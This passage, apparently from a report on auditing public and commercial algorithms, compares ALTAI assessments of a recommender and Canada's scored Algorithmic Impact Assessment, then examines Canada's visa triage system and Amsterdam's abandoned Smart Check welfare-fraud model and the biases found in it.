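The company therefore gave its highest marks to a requirement that one analyst scored zero. The assessors also disagreed about societal and environmental well-being, which was Analyst 3's highest score and one of the company's lowest. They came closest to agreeing on technical robustness and safety, which they all scored fairly low.

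The researchers then asked the company how useful the exercise had been for judging the recommender's quality and functions, and whether it would influence future ones. The company replied, "Very little useful," though it also called the method very thorough. The questions seemed aimed at businesses that develop their own algorithms.

Tokas and colleagues found the recommendations relevant but generic. One was to provide a "stop button", which makes sense for an autonomous machine but is hard to interpret for an online shop. The tool also didn't show which answers had led to which recommendations, so it was difficult to decide what to do first.

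### Why the assessors disagreed

The assessors had no full description of the recommender's design or training data, and no results from tests of its accuracy, bias or security. The company's staff could not answer several questions either because, as the technical lead explained, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The website has no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess. A cautious assessor might treat the lack of bias test results as a failure, while another might assume that the supplier had run the test.

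Assessors could also interpret the questions differently. Transparency, for example, covers tracing a decision back to the data, explaining it, and communicating with users. Suppose a shop clearly tells customers that it personalises recommendations but does not know how the model ranks items. An assessor who focuses on the customer notice might give it a 4, and one who focuses on the model might give it a 0. Tokas and colleagues do not break the transparency scores down this far, so this is only a possible explanation for the gap.

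Expertise affects which problems an assessor notices. A data-protection specialist may spot a missing consent form, and a machine-learning specialist may spot a missing test. Tokas and colleagues doubt that any single role has all the technical, legal and organisational knowledge the list requires.

With enough documentation, assessors can in principle verify whether a system is robust, but assessing fairness and societal well-being also involves value judgements. For example, a recommender for used goods may lead people to buy used items instead of new ones, or it may persuade them to buy things they don't need. Two assessors with the same sales figures could still disagree about whether the recommender is good for society.

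Four assessments of one product are enough to show that ALTAI does not ensure agreement, even among assessors who have practised together and agreed on the scope. They cannot show how often gaps this large occur. To estimate assessor agreement properly, researchers need to assess several systems and compare the differences between assessors with the differences between systems. The study also had no reference assessment based on full documentation, so it cannot show which assessment was most accurate.

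Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of missing information, ambiguous questions and conflicting values. A larger study could do so by giving the supplier's files to a randomly chosen half of the assessors. If those assessors agreed much more closely than the rest, missing information would be the main cause of disagreement. Their remaining disagreement would come from how they read the questions or from their values.

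### Assessing a system that someone else built

The researchers chose not to ask the supplier for its confidential documents because they wanted to work with the information a deployer can realistically expect. Suppliers may withhold documents to protect trade secrets or security. The result is therefore relevant to many ordinary buyers, though a large customer might be able to negotiate better access.

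McCormack and Bendechache (2024) found the same difficulty in *Ethical AI Governance*, a review of 34 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI. Questionnaires take a long time, and organisations can struggle to complete them when they know little about the external data their systems use.

For the recommender, the assessment of fairness suffered most. A system that uses demographic characteristics may discriminate, but without the supplier's files an assessor can study only its behaviour and the company's own controls. The company could, for example, set up test accounts that differ only in age and compare what the recommender offers them. This might reveal a difference in treatment without explaining its cause.

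The Norwegian study and the car trial left nearly opposite gaps. Borg and colleagues, who took a supplier's point of view, could answer the technical questions but considered the societal ones outside a supplier's role. The Norwegian company knew its customers and its service but could not answer questions about the model. A supplier and a deployer who completed the list together could fill many of each other's gaps, and a buyer could require this in the purchase contract. Tokas and colleagues likewise recommend involving suppliers, and they also suggest writing separate guidance for each role and letting assessors record how confident they are in each answer.

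ALTAI in its present form has been judged best suited to clearly bounded systems that an organisation developed itself, or whose supplier is fully open. The system should also be important enough for questions about safety and human oversight to make sense. Many deployers have instead bought an opaque component inside a larger service.

### A discussion aid with a score

Low agreement between assessors would make a measuring instrument useless, but the expert group never presented ALTAI as one. ALTAI's instructions describe the results as "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement". Dignum and colleagues likewise say their short version reflects an organisation's understanding of trustworthiness and concern for it, but does not fully measure a system's quality.

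Tokas and colleagues largely accept this defence. They found that the process helped them understand the requirements and notice problems, and they recommend treating the charts as material for discussion. Used this way, transparency scores of 0 and 4 can be useful, because a company can see from them that it needs to question its supplier. Questionnaires also have no obvious replacement, since McCormack and Bendechache found that automated methods depend on metrics that do not exist for many aspects of trustworthy AI.

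The defence works well for the questions but less well for the chart. A team can discuss whether a system will erode its employees' skills without scoring the answer. Once the website turns guesses into scores on a common scale, people will treat them as measurements. Radclyffe and colleagues already do, praising ALTAI as an objective tool whose result "boils down to a numerical value that can be measured". They suggest that if a system with a strong score later fails, its owner can claim to have done everything anyone could reasonably expect. The Norwegian company could have shown a transparency score of 0 or 4 after a failure, depending on who filled in the list.

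A discussion aid also has to lead to action, and there is little evidence on whether it does. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) draws on interviews and surveys with 34 AI practitioners, half of whom said they had not fixed the trustworthiness problems they discovered in their projects. The study was not specifically about ALTAI, and a structured list might prompt some of these people to do more. Tokas and colleagues advise teams to repeat the assessment, record their disagreements and use them to revise their answers. Under ALTAI, the organisation decides whether to do any of this, and nobody outside it checks whether it acted on the recommendations.

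## Canada's scored Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The answers produce a score, which determines the safeguards a department needs before launch. The department must also publish its result, whereas a company using ALTAI can keep its chart private.

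The questionnaire is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for federal spending and administration, issued the directive, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, traces both to a white paper that Michael Karlin, a Secretariat employee, published in 2017. Karlin then drafted the directive in an open process with experts from several countries.

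### Which systems the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems that contribute to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, admitting a traveller and opening an investigation. The system must also assist or replace human judgement, handle real cases, and date from after 1 April 2020. An older system is covered if the department changes it significantly.

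Whether the directive applies doesn't depend on the kind of technology. It covers a simple set of rules if officials used their own judgement to write them, but not a program that rejects applicants under 18 if a regulation sets that age. Leaving the final decision to an official doesn't exempt a department. If the welfare office in the earlier example were a federal department, the directive would cover its benefit-ranking model, because the scores help caseworkers decide whom to check. The directive also covers tools that screen CVs for public-service jobs, but not a chatbot that only points people to government websites.

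The directive's coverage has some large gaps. The Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses Canadians' taxes, is exempt under its own statute. National security systems are exempt too, although the Secretariat wants departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* affects private companies only as suppliers. A department that buys proprietary software must secure the government's right to inspect and test it, and to bring in outside auditors. Such a right might have helped the Norwegian company that could not answer ALTAI's questions about its ready-made recommender.

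### When departments complete and publish it

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase to learn which safeguards to plan for, and again before launch to check that the answers describe the system it built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official instruction page, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, tells departments to publish the second version on the government's open data portal in English and French.

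After launch, the department must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or fall into the top two impact levels, but lets the department set the interval.

The Secretariat recommends that the assessment be completed by a team with expertise in the service, its clients, the data and the system's design. Departments must also consult their lawyers before they start developing or buying a system. But this is still a self-assessment, since the department chooses the answers. Outside experts are involved only through a separate peer review, which the lowest-scoring systems don't need.

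### From answers to an impact level

Departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures they have taken to reduce it. The table shows the maximum score for each area and invented scores for the benefit-ranking model.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
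| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | **90** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The project questions cover the reasons for automating and whether the service deals with disadvantaged groups. For impact, the department estimates effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, including how long they last and whether they are reversible. The other mitigation measures include bias checks on the data, audit trails, ways to appeal, and privacy protection.

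The department adds up its risk points to get a raw score, $R$, and its mitigation points to get $M$. If $M$ is at least 80% of the maximum, which works out at 61.6 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result is the current score, $S$:

$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 61.6 \\ 0.85R & \text{if } M \ge 61.6 \end{cases}$$

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV covers everything above that.

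The benefit-ranking model has 90 risk points, a raw score of 53%, which would put it at level III. Its 62 mitigation points are the fewest that qualify for a reduction, which lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and puts the model at level II.

The Government of Canada publishes the questionnaire's source code, which partly confirms this account. The value stored for each answer ends in its weight, so a "Yes" stored as item1-3 would add three points and a "No" stored as item2-0 would add none. The code's introductory documentation mentions that the software combines the raw and mitigation scores, but it doesn't give the 80% threshold or the 15% deduction, so the source for those figures is the Secretariat's instructions.

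The maximum scores also change between versions. In autumn 2024, the questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Readers of a published result, such as the one for the immigration department's visa triage system, therefore need the maximums from the version used for that assessment. A raw score of 60 is 36% of today's maximum, but would be 50% if an earlier version had a maximum of 120.

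### What each level requires

At every impact level, departments must test for bias, monitor outcomes, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system works. Other duties depend on the score, and the table lists the main ones in the 2023 version of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
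| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation about the system | Notice and published documentation about the system |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
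| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

The government revised the directive in 2025. Mabkhout confirms that the new version still requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. During consultations, the Secretariat proposed requiring a public notice at level I and approval by an assistant deputy minister (a senior official below the deputy head) at levels I and II.

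The single mitigation point in the example therefore changes what the directive requires. At level III, an official would have to make the final decision to stop a claimant's payment, and the deputy head would have to approve the system. At level II, the directive would allow the software to stop payments by itself, although other laws might not.

Requiring a human decision may also protect people less than it appears to. Mabkhout objects that the directive has no remedy for automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output because it seems neutral. A caseworker who approves every recommendation satisfies the requirement, unless the department's monitoring detects the pattern.

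The department's own answers determine whether a system needs peer review, so a team that underestimates the risks and ends up at level I avoids the outside reviewer who might have noticed the mistake. At level II or above, the department chooses the expert, who may be a contractor. The proposals for the 2025 revision would have reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the system. This would help at level II and above, but not at level I, where no review takes place.

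### What the fixed weights leave out

The Secretariat says that each weight reflects how much risk a question introduces or mitigates, but its instructions don't explain how it chose the numbers. Fixed weights still have an advantage over the risk tables that Gavornik and colleagues would add to ALTAI, because a department can't lower the weight of an inconvenient question, and two departments that give the same answers get the same score.

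Respondents may not give the same answers. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Secretariat has written a guide to improve "the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses", which suggests that consistency was a concern. The disagreements in the Norwegian ALTAI trial are a reason to take that concern seriously. Publishing the weights also lets a team work out which answers would lower a system's level. The government had a good reason to publish them, since it wanted outsiders to follow the tool's development and other countries to reuse it.

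How the points are divided matters more for downstream effects. The data questions carry 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision would score 60 points, or 36% of the total, and would be at level II if it scored zero everywhere else. Severe effects alone therefore can't take a system to level III, where a human has to make the final decision. Few real systems would score this way, because software with severe effects on people usually handles personal data too.

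Adding up points also ignores how problems combine. A decision that is hard to reverse, or one that the official can't explain, may be tolerable if it has only one of these problems. A system with both may be much worse than either problem suggests, but its score is only the sum of the two.

The questionnaire covers the effects of decisions as well as errors. The welfare office could count the six-week stop in payments as an economic impact on claimants. But each system has its own assessment, and the scoring does not add up the effects of several systems on the same person.

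Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted no one could still score 67 points, or 87%, and get the 15% deduction. Metcalf and colleagues, who want affected communities involved in assessments, would probably see this as a serious flaw.

### The step at 80%

Below the threshold, mitigation has no effect on the score. A department with 61 mitigation points gets the same result as one with none, and a department with 77 gets the same deduction as one with 62. The score therefore gives a team just below the threshold a strong incentive to find one more point, but gives no such incentive to a team far below it.

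The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is slightly above a boundary. With the current maximum, systems with raw scores from about 86 to 99 can drop from level III to level II, and those with scores from about 128 to 149 can drop from IV to III. A system with 110 points remains at level III whatever its department does.

The instructions give no reason for the step. It is stricter than a sliding scale, on which the deduction would rise evenly from zero to 15% as mitigation points increased, because half-finished safeguards bring no deduction. The benefit-ranking model needs a deduction of only about 6% to reach level II, so a sliding scale would get it there with 32 of the 77 mitigation points. If the government wanted to discourage departments from relying on weak measures, the step is a reasonable method, though a sliding scale might seem fairer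 and the exact threshold looks arbitrary.

A harder problem is that the deduction can remove the requirements that led to it. Suppose the first assessment puts the model at level III, and the department responds by adding audit trails and an easier way to appeal. These measures lift the model's mitigation score above 80% in the second assessment, so it falls to level II. The department no longer needs a human to make the final decision, even though a missed rent payment hurts a claimant as much as before.

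The Secretariat says that only a new assessment can change a system's level, even after a department carries out the required measures. This prevents a department from lowering the level informally, but the second assessment is compulsory anyway. The government could avoid the problem by scoring mitigation separately. It could then base the human's role on the raw score and use the mitigation score to decide how often to review the system.

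### Answers that nobody knows

Canada's questionnaire, unlike ALTAI, has a rule for questions that a team can't answer: "If the answer to a question is unknown, select the lowest score option."

The rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. But it also means that unknown risks add nothing to the score. If the welfare office could not answer five risk questions whose true answers would add three points each, its raw score would fall from 90 to 75, or 44% of the maximum. This would put the model at level II even without a deduction for mitigation. A department that investigated its system thoroughly could therefore face stricter duties than one that did not.

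The Secretariat doesn't explain the rule. It tells departments to answer every question so that the score is accurate, and to have documentary evidence available on request. The rule is easiest to defend for the first assessment, when the team has not yet chosen a model or collected data. If every open question counted as a high risk, almost any project might start at level III or IV, and the team would learn little from the result about what to plan for.

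By the second assessment, the department is about to use the system on real people, so an unanswered question is a warning sign. Giving unknown risks the highest score at that stage would be safer. The government could also keep the current rule and require departments to publish the number of unknown answers, so that readers could see how much too low the score might be.

### What the third review found

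Officials have reviewed the directive four times. The first review clarified requirements and strengthened those on transparency and quality. The second led to written guidance, and the third and fourth led to larger changes.

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, describes the problems as the Secretariat's own policy team saw them in April 2022. The directive then covered only services to people outside government, so a department could use AI to assess its own employees without completing the questionnaire. News that departments were using AI in hiring had added to calls for a wider scope.

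Bitar and colleagues also found that the directive required departments to explain decisions in a "meaningful" way but didn't define the word. Departments had to test their data for bias, but not the model. They had to obtain peer reviews but didn't have to publish anything about them, and the directive was unclear about when they should publish the questionnaire's results. It also did little to make departments justify using automation in the first place.

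The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) dealt with most of these points. From April 2023, the directive covered internal decisions such as hiring, performance management and security screening. Before launching a system, departments had to publish the questionnaire and either the peer review or a summary of it. The Secretariat added questions on the reasons for automation and on people with disabilities. New systems had six months to meet the new requirements, and existing ones had a year.

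The government also extended the interval between reviews of the directive from six months to two years. According to Mabkhout, the shorter cycle had kept the directive under constant revision and left too little time to consult people properly.

### What the fourth review changed

In the fourth review, the Secretariat addressed compliance by proposing that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview of these summaries. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. This could be the most useful change for the welfare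 office, because it would have to record and review complaints about unpaid rent.

The Secretariat gave reasons for several of its proposals:

- Departments would lose the option of publishing a system's specifications in an academic journal in place of a peer review, because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to cover all the technical and ethical questions.
- People would receive notice of level I systems too, for the sake of transparency and accountability.
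- Departments would no longer have to release their source code, because the government had dropped that requirement for its other software.

The Secretariat also asked for views on banning some uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. A ban would go further than the scoring, which allows even a system with the maximum score to operate if the Treasury Board approves it. In the draft criteria for a ban, the Secretariat mentioned the cumulative effects of AI on individuals and communities, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

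The 2025 directive adopted at least part of this package. According to Mabkhout, departments must now approve their assessments before publishing them and test whether a system might infringe people's rights and freedoms. Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General, were exempt in 2023, but the Secretariat's 2025 scope guide does not list them among the excluded institutions. The questionnaire has grown by 21 questions since the consultation.

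### How many systems have an assessment

By the third review, three years after the directive took effect, departments had published five assessments. Bitar and colleagues pointed out that the directive applied only to systems developed or bought since April 2020, and that the pandemic had taken up many departments' resources. Some institutions may not have known about the directive or understood which systems it covered. The team expected departments to start publishing assessments faster.

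By April 2024, the public register held 18 assessments, while researchers had counted 303 automated tools in the federal government. The government said this was because the directive does not apply to every tool. It does exclude many, including research projects, older systems, clerical software and anything the tax agency uses, but it is unclear from these totals alone whether the exclusions account for the other 285 tools.

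In November 2025, the government published its first AI Register, which lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. In 2026, Mabkhout counted 32 published assessments. Mabkhout takes the difference as a sign that the directive has had limited effect so far, but acknowledges that the directive may not cover every system on the list. Since the third review, departments have published about seven assessments a year, with no sign that the pace increased between the first two years and the next two.

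Dividing 32 by 409 gives 8%, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the Register includes systems that departments are only considering or developing, which don't need a final assessment yet. The Register also lists AI systems, so it may omit simpler software that the directive covers. Calculating a compliance rate would require the number of systems in use that fall under the directive.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, a 2026 paper for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Das, Tessono and colleagues studied all 409 entries. They counted the systems by user, developer and stage of development, then coded the descriptions for what they reveal about human discretion, administrative procedures and the algorithm itself. One author did the initial coding, and the team settled disagreements through discussion but did not calculate how closely the coders agreed.

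They found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, mostly to improve efficiency. The directive can still cover internal systems, so this figure does not by itself support the government's explanation. The benefit-ranking model, for example, would be used internally and still be covered. Since 2023, the directive has also covered decisions about the government's own employees.

Das and colleagues are mainly concerned that the Register's entries describe a system's purpose, technical abilities, data sources and supplier, but rarely the training staff need, the discretion they have or how they deal with uncertain results. The tools look reliable to readers, who have little information to use if they want to contest a decision. The study examined the entries, not the offices, so it doesn't show that staff lack training or discretion.

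The questionnaire covers much of what Das and colleagues find missing from the Register, including how people can appeal and what records the system keeps. But most systems on the Register have no published assessment. None of the main Register fields listed by Das and colleagues shows whether the directive applies to a system. Adding a column that links to the assessment or gives a reason for not having one would let outsiders test the government's explanation for the missing assessments.

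### Who can enforce the directive

The consequences of breaking the directive range from extra training to financial penalties for officials and limits on an institution's powers. When Bitar and colleagues wrote their review, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone. Mabkhout notes that departments need the Treasury Board's approval for their funding, which gives the Board considerable power over them if it chooses to use it.

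A person harmed by a system has less power, because the directive is an internal instruction to officials and creates no rights for outsiders. A claimant can use the usual appeals to challenge the decision to stop a payment, and a court can review whether it was lawful and reasonable. But Mabkhout finds no mechanism in the directive for the claimant to demand a missing assessment or dispute a wrong score.

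Enforcement therefore depends largely on the Secretariat, which also helps departments complete the questionnaire. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed an annual overview. If the overview named every system covered by the directive, including those without a published assessment, journalists and members of parliament could ask a particular department why an assessment was missing.

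## Visa triage in Canada and welfare-fraud detection in Amsterdam

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has sorted visitor visa applications since 2018 using a system with a published assessment. Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, assessed it with half a dozen tools, and abandoned it in 2023 after a trial on real applicants. Both governments built their own systems, so neither could attribute gaps in its knowledge to a supplier.

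### How the visa system sorts applications

IRCC began with online applications from China and India because they were the most numerous and offered plenty of structured data, according to Nalbandian (2021) in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*. It also considered a refused visit less serious than a refused application for permanent residence. Nalbandian based this account partly on interviews with government employees. Of the 198 people Nalbandian contacted, 89% declined, many because they feared sharing confidential information.

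An applicant has to be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility means meeting the requirements for the visa, such as convincing an officer that you will leave Canada on time. Admissibility covers security, criminal record, health and similar grounds. The system approves eligibility only, in this order:

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out applications that need individual attention, such as those that require extra documents. These go straight to an officer.
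2. Rules derived from past applications by machine learning sort the rest into three tiers.
3. The system approves eligibility for tier 1, the simplest cases. A typical one is a returning visitor with a good travel history.
4. Officers decide eligibility for tiers 2 and 3.
5. An officer checks every applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision.

The system can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, so every refusal comes from an officer. It may still make mistakes by approving someone an officer would have questioned, or by sending a simple case to an officer and making that applicant wait longer than necessary.

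To check for mistaken approvals, IRCC gives 10% of tier 1 applications each day to officers who don't know that the system has already approved them. Up to February 2020, the officers and the system agreed 99% of the time. The blind check is a good design, but the high agreement is unsurprising because tier 1 is supposed to contain only people whom officers would very probably approve anyway. The check also leaves out tiers 2 and 3, where any needless waiting would occur.

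In January 2022, IRCC extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). By then the system had helped process more than a million applications, and IRCC said that routine ones could be assessed 87% faster. A briefing for Parliament, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), shows that this figure applies to the eligibility assessment. The applicant's total wait, which includes the admissibility check, may have fallen much less.

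### What the published assessment contains

According to the Open Government Portal, IRCC released its Algorithmic Impact Assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the extension. The original pilot predated the directive that requires such assessments, so IRCC released the assessment more than three years after it began using the system.

The result was impact level II, or moderate. IRCC selected "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, reasoning that the system sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows the law. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found that only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. Readers can learn from the other answers that IRCC tests for bias and logs when officers override the system, but many of the supporting documents are not public. IRCC gives little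 detail about which facts determine an applicant's tier or how the tier affects waiting time.

The level II rating had little effect on the most important safeguard, which is that officers make every refusal. IRCC designed the system that way in 2018, and level II does not require a human decision. If IRCC dropped this safeguard, it would have to reassess the system, and the new answers might raise its level.

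Nalbandian reports that IRCC had also helped to shape the questionnaire by giving the Treasury Board Secretariat feedback during its development, because the visa system was one of the government's most concrete examples of AI. Consulting people with experience made sense, but it made the questionnaire a less independent test of their system.

By late 2023, IRCC had published seven assessments, and its *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023) lists all seven at level II. They covered systems as different as a tool for spotting fraud trends and one that processes emergency travel for Ukrainians. IRCC may build most of its systems with similar caution, but identical grades don't help anyone decide which system needs a closer look.

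### The peer review

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the method in 2018, before the first launch. It called the methodology "excellent" and praised the choice of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests. It also examined how the developers handled the small number of refusals in their data and endorsed retraining the model every three months.

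The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. IRCC kept the simpler model because it was easier to explain. A member of the development team told Nalbandian that more opaque models had performed only slightly better.

Nalbandian objects that the government was assessing itself, because the Council is part of it, and recommends a review by an outside body with no stake in the result. The public record, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), acknowledges that the Council's review does not cover everything in the later directive. The Council also wrote the review more than three years before IRCC extended the system to the rest of the world.

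### What applicants discussed on Reddit

Das and colleagues compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada, the oldest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts by meaning into 42 clusters. Two researchers reviewed the clusters by hand and found three specifically about visitor visas: reasons for refusal, waiting times, and when and how to apply. They then coded the posts in these three clusters, roughly 160 posts or about 5% of the collection.

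They describe three differences, or asymmetries, between the system that IRCC documented and the one that applicants experienced:

- Epistemic asymmetry is unequal access to the reasons for a decision. IRCC and its reviewers can inspect the model, while applicants try to work out the criteria from one another's results. One post described a traveller who had reported C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover and was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. "Is this not enough?" the writer asked.
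- Jurisdictional asymmetry is unequal exposure to the same rules, depending on where people come from and where they apply. An Afghan living in Kuwait wondered whether to apply alone or with family, and how much money to show. IRCC's assessment mentions bias tests for gender but says little about nationality or wealth.
- Temporal-relational asymmetry is the effect of waiting on families, jobs and plans. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. They had already been refused once, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their later chances.

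These posts can't show that the algorithm caused any of the problems. An officer refused the stopover visa, and the system could not have recommended the refusal. Applicants don't know which tier they were in, so neither they nor the researchers can tell whether a long wait came from the sorting, a staff shortage or a rise in applications. Lawyers' complaints about generic refusal letters concern Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that IRCC's officers use. The three clusters also aren't limited to visitor visas, since one quoted post is about a permit for someone with a job offer.

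The posts are not a representative sample either, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as one. People who got a visa quickly have little reason to ask strangers for advice. Deleted posts are also missing, and they may include some of the most sensitive cases.

The study's criticism of what the questionnaire measures is more convincing. IRCC judged the system mainly by its effect on decisions, but the system is meant to change how quickly people get them. People with simple applications benefit most directly. IRCC argues that officers then have more time for everyone else, which may be true, but an 87% gain on routine applications doesn't show that complex ones move faster too.

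IRCC could use its own records to investigate this. Nalbandian describes the 10% of tier 1 applications in the daily check as a random sample, so the difference in waiting time between them and the other 90% would estimate how much time automatic approval saves a routine applicant. For complex applications, researchers could compare China and India, where the system started in 2018, with countries that joined in 2022. The intervening pandemic would complicate the comparison, but the result would still be better evidence than a few Reddit posts or a questionnaire.

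### Amsterdam's safeguards

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, closely resembles the benefit-ranking model imagined at the start. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. Investigators may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and the investigation can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

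Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. People who receive too much welfare have to repay the excess, and the city predicted that the model would spare up to 125 of them from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their findings on the project. The magazine's article, republished as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), explains that the city was so careful because a national algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

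Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. They chose a model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city listed its assessment tools in the national algorithm register, under City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*:

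- a data protection impact assessment;
- a human rights and algorithms impact assessment, a Dutch form of fundamental rights impact assessment;
- an AI impact assessment;
- a quick scan of information security;
- an ethics guide;
- the Court of Auditors' framework for algorithms.

The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

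The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. After the council's first comments, the city reduced the number of variables and removed age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

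Amsterdam went ahead with the project. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents the project as a case of public involvement and credits the council with "valuable input".

### The bias found before the pilot

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared groups by the share of all applicants whom the model had wrongly flagged. For a group $g$ with $N_g$ applicants, of whom the model wrongly flags $FP_g$, this is

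$$\frac{FP_g}{N_g} = s_g \times d_g,$$

where $s_g$ is the share of the group that the model flags and $d_g$ is the share of those flags that turn out to be wrong. The figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* give

$$\text{non-Dutch: } 0.530 \times 0.333 = 0.177, \qquad \text{Dutch: } 0.346 \times 0.396 = 0.137.$$

The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities was larger. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, so someone who compared $d_g$, the share of flags that were wrong, would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people. The city compared the share of applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

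To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. The model then learned a weaker connection between a non-Western background and errors.

On the city's measure, $s_g \times d_g$, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap in $d_g$ grew. Two groups can have equal values of both only if the model flags them equally often. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

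Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased too, in nearly the opposite direction from the model.

| Who or what did the screening | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), non-Western nationals (almost twice as often), men (by 14%) |
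| Corrected model, in tests | Men and full-time parents; little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals, applicants with children |

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction could hide discrimination against smaller groups. For example, a model might treat migrants fairly on average but still treat migrant women unfairly. The city then ran a pilot, encouraged by internal tests in which the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

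### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city's register, or between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The city had decided in advance that the model had to be unbiased and work better than caseworkers.

The model met neither condition. It flagged more people for investigation, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. It was also biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals.

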